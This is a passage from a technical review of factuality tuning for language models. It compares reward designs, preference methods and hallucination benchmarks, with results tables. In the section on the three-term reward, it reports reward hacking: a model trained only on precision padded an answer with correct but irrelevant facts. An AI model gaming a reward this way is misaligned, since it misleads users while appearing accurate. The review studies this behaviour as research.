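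What transferred between languages is less clear. FactTune improved Qwen2's TruthfulQA score by exactly as much as PKUE did. TruthfulQA's questions also differ in form from FactualBench's, because they are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. SimpleQA is closer in form, but Qwen2 improved there by only 0.4 points, or 16 questions. Training the same models on an English translation of FactualBench would show how much of the gain is lost when the language changes.

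### What a multiple-choice gain shows

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, and its results can differ greatly from those for written answers. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* to test F-DPO, a variant of DPO that puts more weight on factual errors. They trained on general chat preferences, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from biographies.

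GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated, and the team added pairs in which a language model had inserted errors into a correct answer. Where the original preference favoured a hallucinated answer over a factual one, the method swaps them. It then trains on 45,000 pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta-\lambda h)\big)\big].$$

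Here $h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. When $h$ is 0, the loss is the same as DPO's. When $h$ is 1, reaching the same loss requires a gap between the answers that is larger by $\lambda$, which is set to 100 in the main experiments. Each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta-\lambda h))$. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, this sigmoid is 0.5 at the start of ordinary DPO and almost 1 with the penalty. Under DPO it falls as the gap grows, while for pairs with $h=1$, F-DPO keeps it near 1 until the gap approaches 100.

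On 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at choosing the single correct answer (MC1) from 50.0 to 58.5 percent, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2. F-DPO also raised MC2, which measures the probability the model gives to all the true options, from 35.7 to 53.1 percent. A third score, MC3, is identical to MC1 in every published row, although the two are supposed to measure different things, which suggests an error in the scoring or the reporting.

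Even a sound multiple-choice gain doesn't mean that the model will write more truthful answers. The usual scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers, without having it write anything, and the model passes if the true answer ranks first. Suppose that before tuning, the listed true answer has a probability of 0.1 percent and the listed false one 0.2 percent. If tuning lowers these to 0.02 and 0.01 percent, the model passes, although it has become less likely to write the true answer. In most cases it would write something outside the list, which could be true, false or a refusal. DPO can easily produce this pattern because its loss depends on the relative probability of two answers, not on how probable either one is.

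Tests of the written answers are inconclusive. F-DPO slightly lowered two measures of overlap with reference answers, BLEU (from 0.106 to 0.099) and ROUGE-L (from 0.315 to 0.306). Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to shorter and more cautious answers, which is possible, since a true answer worded differently from the reference scores badly on both measures. The model with the best overlap scores, which was trained on factual answers with supervision, had an MC1 accuracy of only 39.3 percent. Checking whether the written answers are true would show which of the two results to believe.

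The closest published evidence comes from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o-mini rated the factual quality of written answers from 0 to 10. F-DPO lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 8.88 to 8.83, and none of the seven tested models' scores changed by more than 0.16. On held-out prompts from the training collection, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that scored below 5 fell from 42.4 to 8.4 percent, but on AlpacaEval it rose from 1.7 to 3.0 percent. Most models had few low-scoring answers on AlpacaEval before tuning, so there was little room for improvement.

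The in-domain scores may also reflect behaviour unrelated to factual accuracy. In one published example, a user asked for instructions on breaking an agency's encryption. The judge gave the ordinary DPO model 1 out of 10 for factuality because it complied, and the F-DPO model 9 because it declined. Refusing is the better response, but it doesn't show that the model knows more facts or states them more accurately.

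## Rare entities and facts the model barely knows

People ask chatbots about minor painters, small towns and uncommon diseases, which few web pages describe. Factuality tuning rarely supplies facts the model is missing, but it can make answers to such questions more accurate, mainly by helping the model use what it already knows or by teaching it to decline.

### Recall, abstention and learning

If a model gives the wrong birth year for a little-known painter, tuning could remove the error in three ways. The model could recall the right year, if it had stored it during pre-training but usually produced another. It could learn the year during tuning, or it could abstain. Recall and learning produce the right answer, while abstention only removes the wrong one.

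A reward on the model's own answers can strengthen recall. If the right year appears in some samples, training makes it more probable. The reward can also teach the model to abstain, provided that some samples are abstentions and score higher than the wrong answers.

Such a reward can't directly reinforce a year that none of the samples contains. In DPO, no preference pair can then include a correct answer. GRPO weights each sampled answer by its advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/s$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer is wrong and earns the same reward, each advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Drawing more samples helps only if the right answer has a nonzero probability $p$ under the model, in which case it appears at least once in $n$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.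 With eight samples, that is 34 percent if $p$ is 5 percent, but 0.8 percent if $p$ is 0.1 percent.

When a question has few possible answers, it is harder to distinguish recall from learning. A model that guesses a birth month at random has an even chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Training then reinforces the correct guess, and the model learns the fact from the checker. This will seldom happen with full dates or names.

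PKUE, the method that trains on short Chinese questions, gets preference pairs only from questions that the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B on 24,000 training questions and obtained at least one correct answer on 16,845, and both correct and incorrect answers on 11,485. The model was never right on about 30 percent of the questions and always right on about 22 percent, which left 48 percent that produced preference pairs.

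Adding questions that are too hard may reduce the gain from training. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on short questions that a related model had answered correctly at least some of the time. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure, rose from 18.5 to 26.3 percent. Training on the unfiltered questions raised it to only 23.1 percent. They ran each version once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

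### How prior knowledge affects the gain

Zhang and colleagues tested whether PKUE training on some questions could improve answers to others that the model used to get wrong every time. They sampled eight answers from Qwen2-7B to each of 500 test questions, before and after training, and grouped the questions by how many of the eight answers were right before training.

| Right answers before | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
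|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 160 | 0% | 3.44% |
| 1 of 8 | 38 | 12.5% | 17.84% |
| 2 of 8 | 31 | 25% | 27.02% |
| 3 of 8 | 25 | 37.5% | 40.00% |
| 4 of 8 | 30 | 50% | 55.42% |
| 5 of 8 | 21 | 62.5% | 70.83% |
| 6 of 8 | 29 | 75% | 77.16% |
| 7 of 8 | 39 | 87.5% | 89.10% |
| 8 of 8 | 127 | 100% | 98.03% |

Accuracy weighted by the number of questions rose from 46.6 to 48.8 percent, close to the 2.5-point gain on the full test set. Most of the increase came from the 213 questions that the model had answered inconsistently, where accuracy rose from 49.7 to 53.4 percent.

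Zhang and colleagues take the 3.44 percent as a sign that PKUE helps the model find answers it previously missed. But some of that improvement would appear without any training, because of regression to the mean. Luck partly determined each question's group, since the groups depend on only eight random samples. If Qwen2 answers a question correctly 5 percent of the time, it has a 66 percent chance of getting all eight samples wrong. Sampling such questions again would produce some right answers, so the never-right group would seem to improve, and the always-right group would seem to get worse for the same reason.

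The published counts allow a rough estimate of the effect. Set aside one of the eight original answers to each question at random, and use the other seven to predict it. Among the 38 questions with one right answer, the answer set aside is the right one in an eighth of cases, or 4.75 questions on average. In those cases, and for all 160 never-right questions, the other seven answers are wrong. After seven wrong answers, the untuned model therefore gets the next one right about

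$$\frac{4.75}{4.75+160}\approx 2.9\ \text{percent}$$

of the time, and after eight wrong answers the figure should be slightly lower. The tuned model's 3.44 percent is at most about a point better. At the other end, the same method predicts 96.3 percent after seven right answers, so the tuned model's 98.0 percent is probably not a loss at all. Zhang and colleagues could have measured both effects directly by sampling the untuned model a second time.

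The questions the model never answered correctly are also not about rare entities. Zhang and colleagues dropped encyclopedia entries with fewer than 500,000 views, then used GPT-4 to remove questions it rated as obscure. Models can lack facts about popular subjects too. Given eight attempts per question, Baichuan1, another model in the study, answered 94 percent of medical questions correctly at least once, but only 38 percent of film and entertainment questions.

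### Facts that appear once in the training text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect errors about rare facts. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from any pattern, and derive a minimum error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once.

Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in a body of text are about people whose birthday appears only once. A result of Alan Turing's implies that about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays haven't appeared yet. A model that has learned to imitate the text will state birthdays for such people about as often as the source would. It has no information about their birthdays, so nearly all the dates it gives will be wrong.

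The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$E\;\ge\;f-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $E$ is the model's error rate, and $f$, the singleton rate, is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Every question has at least $m$ possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays). $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it rates above a certain threshold and the total probability that the training text gives to those same answers.

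With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 100 million examples and $\delta=0$, the minimum error rate is 18.0 percent. With one million examples, it is 7.7 percent, because the allowance for chance is much larger.

The proof uses singletons, the facts a model has seen once, to estimate how many facts the text leaves out. It does not imply that models get the singletons wrong. A second part of the theorem shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, but only if it remembers nearly everything it has seen. Real models recall rarely mentioned facts less well, so tuning has some room to improve recall there.

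The minimum applies to models fresh from pre-training, whose training objective keeps $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues note that other models need not hallucinate, since a system that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no errors. Factuality tuning can lower the error rate in the same way, by making the model abstain where it would have answered before tuning. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how far tuning can reduce errors, but for arbitrary facts that never appeared in training, tuning can reduce them only by making the model abstain.

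*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's 2024 lower bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements. It derives further lower bounds to complement theirs. This criticism doesn't directly apply to the 2025 theorem, where the term that depends on corpus size shrinks as $N$ grows.

A more practical limit of the bound is that many facts aren't arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts and systematic ones, which follow from underlying rules. A model might infer an obscure politician's country from their name, but not their birthday. The bound has little bearing on facts that can be inferred this way. Within its assumptions, it has some experimental support. The same paper cites simulations by Miao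 and Kearns in which changing the novelty of the training set changed the hallucination rate as predicted.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

A developer can try to add missing facts by training on true text that the model didn't generate. The FLAME pilot suggested that this might also teach the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues summarize an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information lowered the hallucination rate at first but raised it later. If that holds generally, a test early in training could miss the harm.

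In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues trained models to write long answers, using either Wikipedia text or the model's own text after removing the claims that Wikipedia didn't support. Both sets had the same number of claims per example. On biographies, Mistral-7B's precision was 54.9 percent after training on Wikipedia text and 69.5 percent after training on its own text. On film and book plots, the figures were 34.4 and 67.5 percent.

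Training Llama-2 on Wikipedia made its biographies a fifth as long but hardly changed their precision (31.6 to 32.9 percent). Training it on its own text, with claims chosen at random and many of them false, gave a precision of 42.2 percent.

Newman and colleagues then used their probe of the model's hidden states to select claims from the Wikipedia text. This raised Mistral's precision from 54.9 to 66.9 percent on biographies and from 34.4 to 64.8 percent on plots. The unselected text was presumably just as true, so the improvement must have come from which facts were kept. That fits the idea that training on unfamiliar facts lowers precision. However, the unselected version used the first claims in each article, while the selected version drew on all of them, so the two sets may also have differed in the kind of information they contained. For Llama-2, filtering with the probe removed every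 Wikipedia claim about people, which left nothing to train on.

### Gains on popular and obscure entities

If unfamiliar facts cause the harm, removing them should help most with rare entities. To test this, Newman and colleagues divided their test entities into four equal groups by how often each name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of web text. They used RedPajama because the models' own training data isn't public.

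Mistral trained on its own text wrote more precise biographies when that text was filtered with the probe rather than with Wikipedia. The gap was about 19 points for each of the two rarest groups of people, 17 for the next group and 6.5 for the most frequently mentioned. Llama-2's gap similarly fell from about 12 points to 3. On medical terms, Mistral's gap was about the same for the rarest (10.4 points) and the most frequent (10.9).

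These figures compare two ways of filtering the training data, so they don't show that tuning helps most with rare people. Both tuned models could have gained more on famous people than on obscure ones, with the probe only narrowing that gap. The size of the differences is also uncertain, because Mistral's four biography figures average about 15 points, twice the 7-point difference in the study's overall results.

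Fan and colleagues compared trained and untuned models on short questions. Their method, CorVer, combines a reward for the final answer with a reward for each sentence. A correct answer gains 2 points, and a wrong or missing one loses 1. To score a sentence, a small program extracts two entities from it, such as a team and a trophy, and counts how often they occur near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence loses 0.2 points if there are no matches and gains 0.1 if there are at least 20.

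The table shows the gains on PopQA in percentage points. Each quarter contains about 3,570 questions.

| Model | Least popular | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most popular | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
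| Qwen3-14B | 12.4 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 13.1 |

Every model improved in every popularity quarter, and each improved most on the most popular entities. Gains averaged 12.3 points in the most popular quarter and 7.0 in the least popular. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 1.5 points in the least popular quarter, or 55 more correct answers out of 3,573.

Learning new facts can explain very little of this gain. Training ran for 100 steps with three or four questions each, so a model trained on at most 400 questions before answering more than 14,000. It must have become better at recalling facts it had already learned, or more likely to attempt an answer.

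The second possibility matters because the test prompt tells the model to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer, while the training penalizes that reply as heavily as a wrong answer. A model that used to decline would learn to guess, and some guesses about obscure entities would be right. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the CorVer models declined. A small check on TruthfulQA, in which another language model judged 100 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, suggests that both changes occurred. After training, truthful but uninformative answers fell from ten to one. Untruthful answers also fell, from 56 to 45, so the model was not simply guessing more.

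The sentence reward could disadvantage rare facts, since a true statement about an obscure person may have no matches in Wikipedia. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 24 percent of those with no matches were correct. Even so, Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.3 percent on PopQA as a whole with the sentence reward and 20.1 percent without it. They don't break that comparison down by popularity.

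A stricter test would use PopQA's long-tail subset, which contains 1,399 entities that very few people look up on Wikipedia. The least popular quarter in the table has more than twice as many questions, so it includes many less obscure entities. *KARLA* (2026) uses the long-tail subset to evaluate models that draw on a knowledge base.

### How the reward treats refusals

Models tend to answer even when the subject is obscure, unless they are given a reason to abstain. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 39 long-tail questions, such as how many goals Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got 73.7 percent right and 25.0 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1.3 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 declined none and got 32.1 percent wrong.

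Kalai and colleagues attribute this habit of guessing partly to how benchmarks score answers. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess never scores worse than abstaining. They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold $t$ in the question. An answer given with confidence $q$ then has an expected score of $q-(1-q)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$.

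The reward in *KnowRL* (2025) includes a term that follows the same rule, although the model isn't told the threshold. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's confidence is above two thirds. CorVer's reward penalizes refusals and wrong answers equally, so the model does better on average by answering whenever it has any chance of being right.

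Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same questions with CorVer and, separately, with KnowRL. Accuracy on PopQA rose from 17.7 to 22.2 percent with CorVer and fell to 11.4 percent with KnowRL. After another 100 steps, the KnowRL model declined to answer 26,868 of the 40,964 questions in five tests. The methods differ in how they check facts as well as in how they treat refusals, so the treatment of refusals may not explain the whole gap.

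Accuracy alone is an unfair measure of KnowRL, which aims to avoid wrong answers. Fan and colleagues also quote KnowRL's original results for the reasoning model Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, which count wrong answers and refusals separately. The share of correct answers below is what remains after subtracting both.

| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Before | 2.3% | 76.3% | 21.3% |
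| SimpleQA | After | 2.0% | 60.3% | 37.7% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Before | 9.0% | 67.0% | 24.0% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | After | 7.3% | 52.3% | 40.3% |

The improvement came entirely from abstention, and the abstention was barely selective. On the Chinese questions, the model gave up about nine wrong answers for every correct one, while declining at random would have removed more than seven for each correct one. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests 300 questions per test. If so, the model lost only five correct answers in Chinese and one in English, too few to show whether it had learned which of its answers to doubt.

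Even well-chosen refusals could affect some people more than others. Newman and colleagues warn that a model may know less about people of certain genders or races and learn to refuse requests for their biographies more often.

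## Reasoning models and online reinforcement learning

Developers usually train reasoning models with online reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check each result. Several comparisons have found that these models, which write a chain of thought before answering, state more falsehoods than ordinary chat models. Online reinforcement learning with a factuality reward reduces the errors, even on prompts unlike those used in training. Most of the evidence comes from long answers and fairly small open models.

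### Do reasoning models make more factual errors?

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 Meta study revised in July 2026, compares two reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same developers. Both reasoning models did worse on all six sets of prompts that call for long answers. Across these sets, the share of unsupported claims was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B.

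QwQ's answers contained more supported claims than Qwen2.5's (27.3 versus 21.9 on average), but unsupported claims also doubled, from about 20 to 43, according to a rough estimate from the published scores. DeepSeek-R1 made fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3 and more unsupported ones. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers, in 68 percent of comparisons for QwQ and 55 percent for DeepSeek-R1, so a general helpfulness test would have missed the increase in unsupported claims.

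*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* provides a similar comparison between two models built from the same pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-14B. The ordinary chat version scored 61.1 percent on biographies, while a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 48.7 percent. On LongFact, the two differed in precision by less than three points.

These models differ in many ways besides whether they reason. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for showing that improving reasoning reduces factual reliability. A single change, with everything else held equal, must raise reasoning ability and lower factual reliability, each by more than a margin fixed in advance. The paper reviews 58 sources and finds no comparison that meets this standard. The trade-off therefore remains unproven, though the review doesn't rule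 it out.

*PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning because it varies the amount of reasoning within one model. The reasoning models it tested hallucinated more than the others overall, but GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. This result calls for some caution because the model often exceeded its output limit at medium and high effort. If it holds, the length of the reasoning can't fully explain why the reasoning models hallucinated more.

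The training recipe is another possible explanation, but the evidence conflicts. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone increased it. It cites another in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after supervised training. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both date from early 2025, so current models may not show a gap of the same size.

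### A reward with three terms

The Meta team suspected that the reasoning models made more errors because their training had rewarded mathematics and code and neglected facts. To test whether a model could learn to reason about facts, the team took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, taught it to write a chain of thought, and trained it with GRPO on the reward

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu J.$$

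As before, $S$ is how many of the answer's $T$ claims are supported, here according to VeriScore. $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero and lowers the score of very short answers. The logarithm rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less, so going from one claim to two adds 0.41, while going from 49 to 50 adds only 0.02. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of detail and the judge's preference.

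The table applies the formula to three answers, with $\mu=0.1$ and assuming that the judge prefers both long answers, but not the short one, to the starting model's answer.

| | One claim, correct | 50 claims, all correct | 50 claims, 40 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| $S/(T+1)$ | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| $\log(1+S)$ | 0.69 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| Reward with $\lambda=0$ | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
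| Reward with $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.57 | 1.47 | 1.26 |

The one-claim answer has the same ordinary precision as the error-free long answer and higher precision than the long answer with ten errors, but it scores lowest under the full reward.

The formula also determines how confident the model should be before it adds a claim. If the claim has a probability $p$ of being correct, it raises the expected value of the first term only when

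$$\frac{S+p}{T+2}>\frac{S}{T+1},\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{S}{T+1}.$$

For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the threshold is 73 percent. Adding a detail term with $\lambda=0.1$ lowers it to about 65 percent, so the model can gain by including claims that are less likely to be supported.

### Correct facts about the wrong subject

An answer can be both precise and detailed without being useful. In an early experiment, the prompt was "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that it had few details about his work, and that it could offer information on immigration law. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both measures, although it contained almost nothing about Wildes, who is best known for fighting John Lennon's deportation.

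This is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without producing the behaviour the developers wanted. The judge's comparison is meant to discourage it. A separate set of training runs shows how much each term matters. Scores are averaged over the six tests, and the win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
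|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained without the judge has the highest precision in the table and 63 percent more supported claims than the starting model. But it also has the lowest win rate, and the team found that it padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant.

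The judge's bonus is small. With $\lambda=0$, an irrelevant answer with 50 correct claims scores 0.98, while a relevant answer with 40 correct claims out of 50 scores 0.88. The bonus still raised the average win rate by 11 points, perhaps because most of the answers that GRPO compares differ less in accuracy than these two.

The reward for the study's main model uses precision and the judge but leaves out the detail term, so the model's increase in supported claims doesn't come from an explicit reward for detail.

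### Results on six sets of long questions

The main model's precision was 23.1 points higher than the starting model's, and its answers contained 23 percent more supported claims. The table gives precision, with the number of supported claims in brackets. The supervised model was trained on the most accurate of ten answers to each prompt, and the last two columns show results after further training of that model.

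| Test | Starting model | Supervised | Then DPO | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% (36.8) | 75.1% (26.2) | 79.7% (32.4) | 79.4% (37.2) |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% (30.7) | 70.1% (22.9) | 79.2% (33.9) | 79.7% (36.9) |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% (28.3) | 65.1% (21.3) | 79.7% (33.0) | 77.1% (34.3) |
| FAVA | 48.3% (30.7) | 62.1% (18.5) | 70.5% (26.6) | 70.3% (30.8) |
| Biographies | 25.9% (10.3) | 36.5% (8.9) | 46.6% (12.1) | 47.1% (14.8) |
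| Factory-Hard | 22.2% (7.8) | 26.6% (7.1) | 50.9% (16.4) | 54.8% (20.2) |
| Average | 45.0% (23.5) | 55.9% (17.5) | 67.8% (25.7) | 68.1% (29.0) |
| Win rate | 50.0% | 51.0% | 37.8% | 54.4% |

LongFact is the test closest to the training data. Another Meta model, Llama 4, generated the 7,000 training prompts using examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and from LongFact, excluding its test questions. One of the generated prompts is "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?" AlpacaFact and FactBench-Hard resemble the WildChat examples because they also consist of requests from chatbot users. FAVA asks for information on many subjects. Biographies are further from the training prompts in subject, and Factory-Hard contains prompts that were difficult for leading models in 2025.

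The gain doesn't shrink steadily as tests get further from the training data. The error rate fell least on LongFact (19.4 points) and most on Factory-Hard (32.6 points), but LongFact started with a lower error rate. Relative to the starting rate, errors fell 29 percent on biographies and 42 to 51 percent on the other five tests. All six tests call for long answers, so they show transfer to new subjects but don't cover short questions or false premises.

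Reinforcement learning produced only part of the gain. The supervised stage raised precision by 10.9 points, mostly by giving up detail, and GRPO then added 12.2 points while restoring the detail.

DPO reached almost the same precision as GRPO. GRPO's clearest advantage was its win rate, 17 points higher, but the two methods were trained toward different goals. The team chose the DPO pairs by precision, with answers of similar length, and did not use the relevance judge. GRPO with only the precision reward had a win rate of 43.5 percent, so about 6 of the 17 points come from the change of algorithm and 11 from the judge. Adding a relevance check to the DPO pairs might have closed much of the gap.

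### All-or-nothing rewards

The Meta experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not a reasoning model, so it doesn't show whether a factuality reward can correct a reasoning model that already makes too many errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which already reason. They trained the models on WildChat prompts that ask for facts, with a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise.

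The reward gives no partial credit, which Chen and colleagues expect will make it harder to exploit through changes of style. It also creates a strong incentive to write less. If each claim independently has a 98 percent chance of being correct, an answer with ten claims has an 82 percent chance of being free of errors, and one with fifty claims has only a 36 percent chance. A refusal gets the full reward because it contradicts nothing, and so does a false claim that none of the retrieved pages addresses. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model works against these incentives.

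The long-answer tests used biographies and WildHallucination, whose subjects come from chatbot conversations. Qwen3-8B's share of wrong claims fell by 39 percent, but the absolute gain is uncertain because Chen and colleagues give the starting rate as 76.2 percent in one place and 61.9 in another. With the higher starting rate, they report final rates of 45.8 percent for the binary reward, 51.7 for a VeriScore reward and 66.9 for DPO. The binary reward barely changed the model's score for general helpfulness, while the VeriScore reward lowered it by 22.8 percent. The VeriScore baseline appears to lack the relevance judge, so it is closer to the "precision only" model in the Meta study than to that study's main model.

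Short questions test transfer better because the form of the answer changes. When Qwen3-8B was told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, its wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 percent. When it was asked for a best guess, its accuracy stayed about the same. Together, these results show that the model had learned to abstain without losing the ability to recall the answers.

Another team had much less success using these rewards on Qwen3. *Only Say What You Know* includes them as baselines for its own method, calibration-aware generation. The scores are F1 at K, averaged over the Meta study's six test sets excluding LongFact.

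| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards improved Llama by more than six points, but neither had much effect on the two smaller Qwen3 models. The use of F1 at K doesn't easily explain the conflict, because Chen and colleagues report that their models kept nearly all their correct claims and dropped false ones, which should raise F1 as well as precision. The training prompts or settings may have differed, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

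*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related reward that also covers short questions. It trains Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, on a mixture of trivia, mathematics and long-form questions. A long answer earns 1 only if every claim is supported, minus small penalties for poor formatting and thin content. A short answer earns 1 if it is correct, 0.1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is wrong, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model's confidence is above 10 percent.

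On 100 biographies, training raised the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were correct from 28.7 to 75.7 percent, while the number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Wrong claims fell from about 12 per biography to two, and correct ones rose from about five to six. The trained model declined roughly 30 percent of the biography requests. Writing less helped a lot on biographies but hurt on LongFact, an easier test where the model was already 90 percent accurate, because it removed about six correct claims per answer to avoid two wrong ones.

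Abstention depended on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts for unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model identified none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Developers who rely on such abstention should test it with the exact prompt that users will have.

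### Rewards for covering the question

Another way to prevent short or irrelevant answers is to reward particular content. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does this with KLCF, which takes the content from the model's own knowledge. Before training, the pre-trained model answers each question eight times. A checker compares the claims in these answers with Wikipedia, and the important supported claims become a checklist.

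During training, KLCF combines three scores. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the share stated correctly among the items that the answer either states correctly or contradicts. Truthfulness is the average score that a small model, trained on the checked claims, gives to everything in the answer. The best-performing version weights recall and precision at a quarter each and truthfulness at a half, and adds smaller terms for quality, length and format.

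Suppose a checklist has 20 items, and an answer states 12 correctly, contradicts two and omits six. Its recall is 0.60 and its checklist precision is 0.86. If its truthfulness is 0.80, the combined score is 0.76. Training requires no web search because the checking was done beforehand.

The trade-off between the parts is large. The next table shows models trained from the Qwen2.5-14B base model. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles.

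| Reward | Biography score | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall at 32 | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Combined | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% |

The training questions include imitations of LongFact and LongWiki, so biographies and Factory are the more distant tests. The combined reward raised precision by about two points on LongFact, twelve on LongWiki and five on Factory, and it raised the biography score by fourteen. As in the Meta study, distance from the training prompts doesn't predict the size of the gain.

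KLCF brought the reasoning model's biography score to 61.2 percent, almost exactly what the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-14B scored without any factuality tuning. On LongFact, the KLCF-tuned reasoning model covered far more facts than the chat model, but its precision was still lower, at 70.4 percent compared with 78.8. Applying KLCF to the chat model raised its biography score to 65.0 percent, so the method doesn't depend on a chain of thought.

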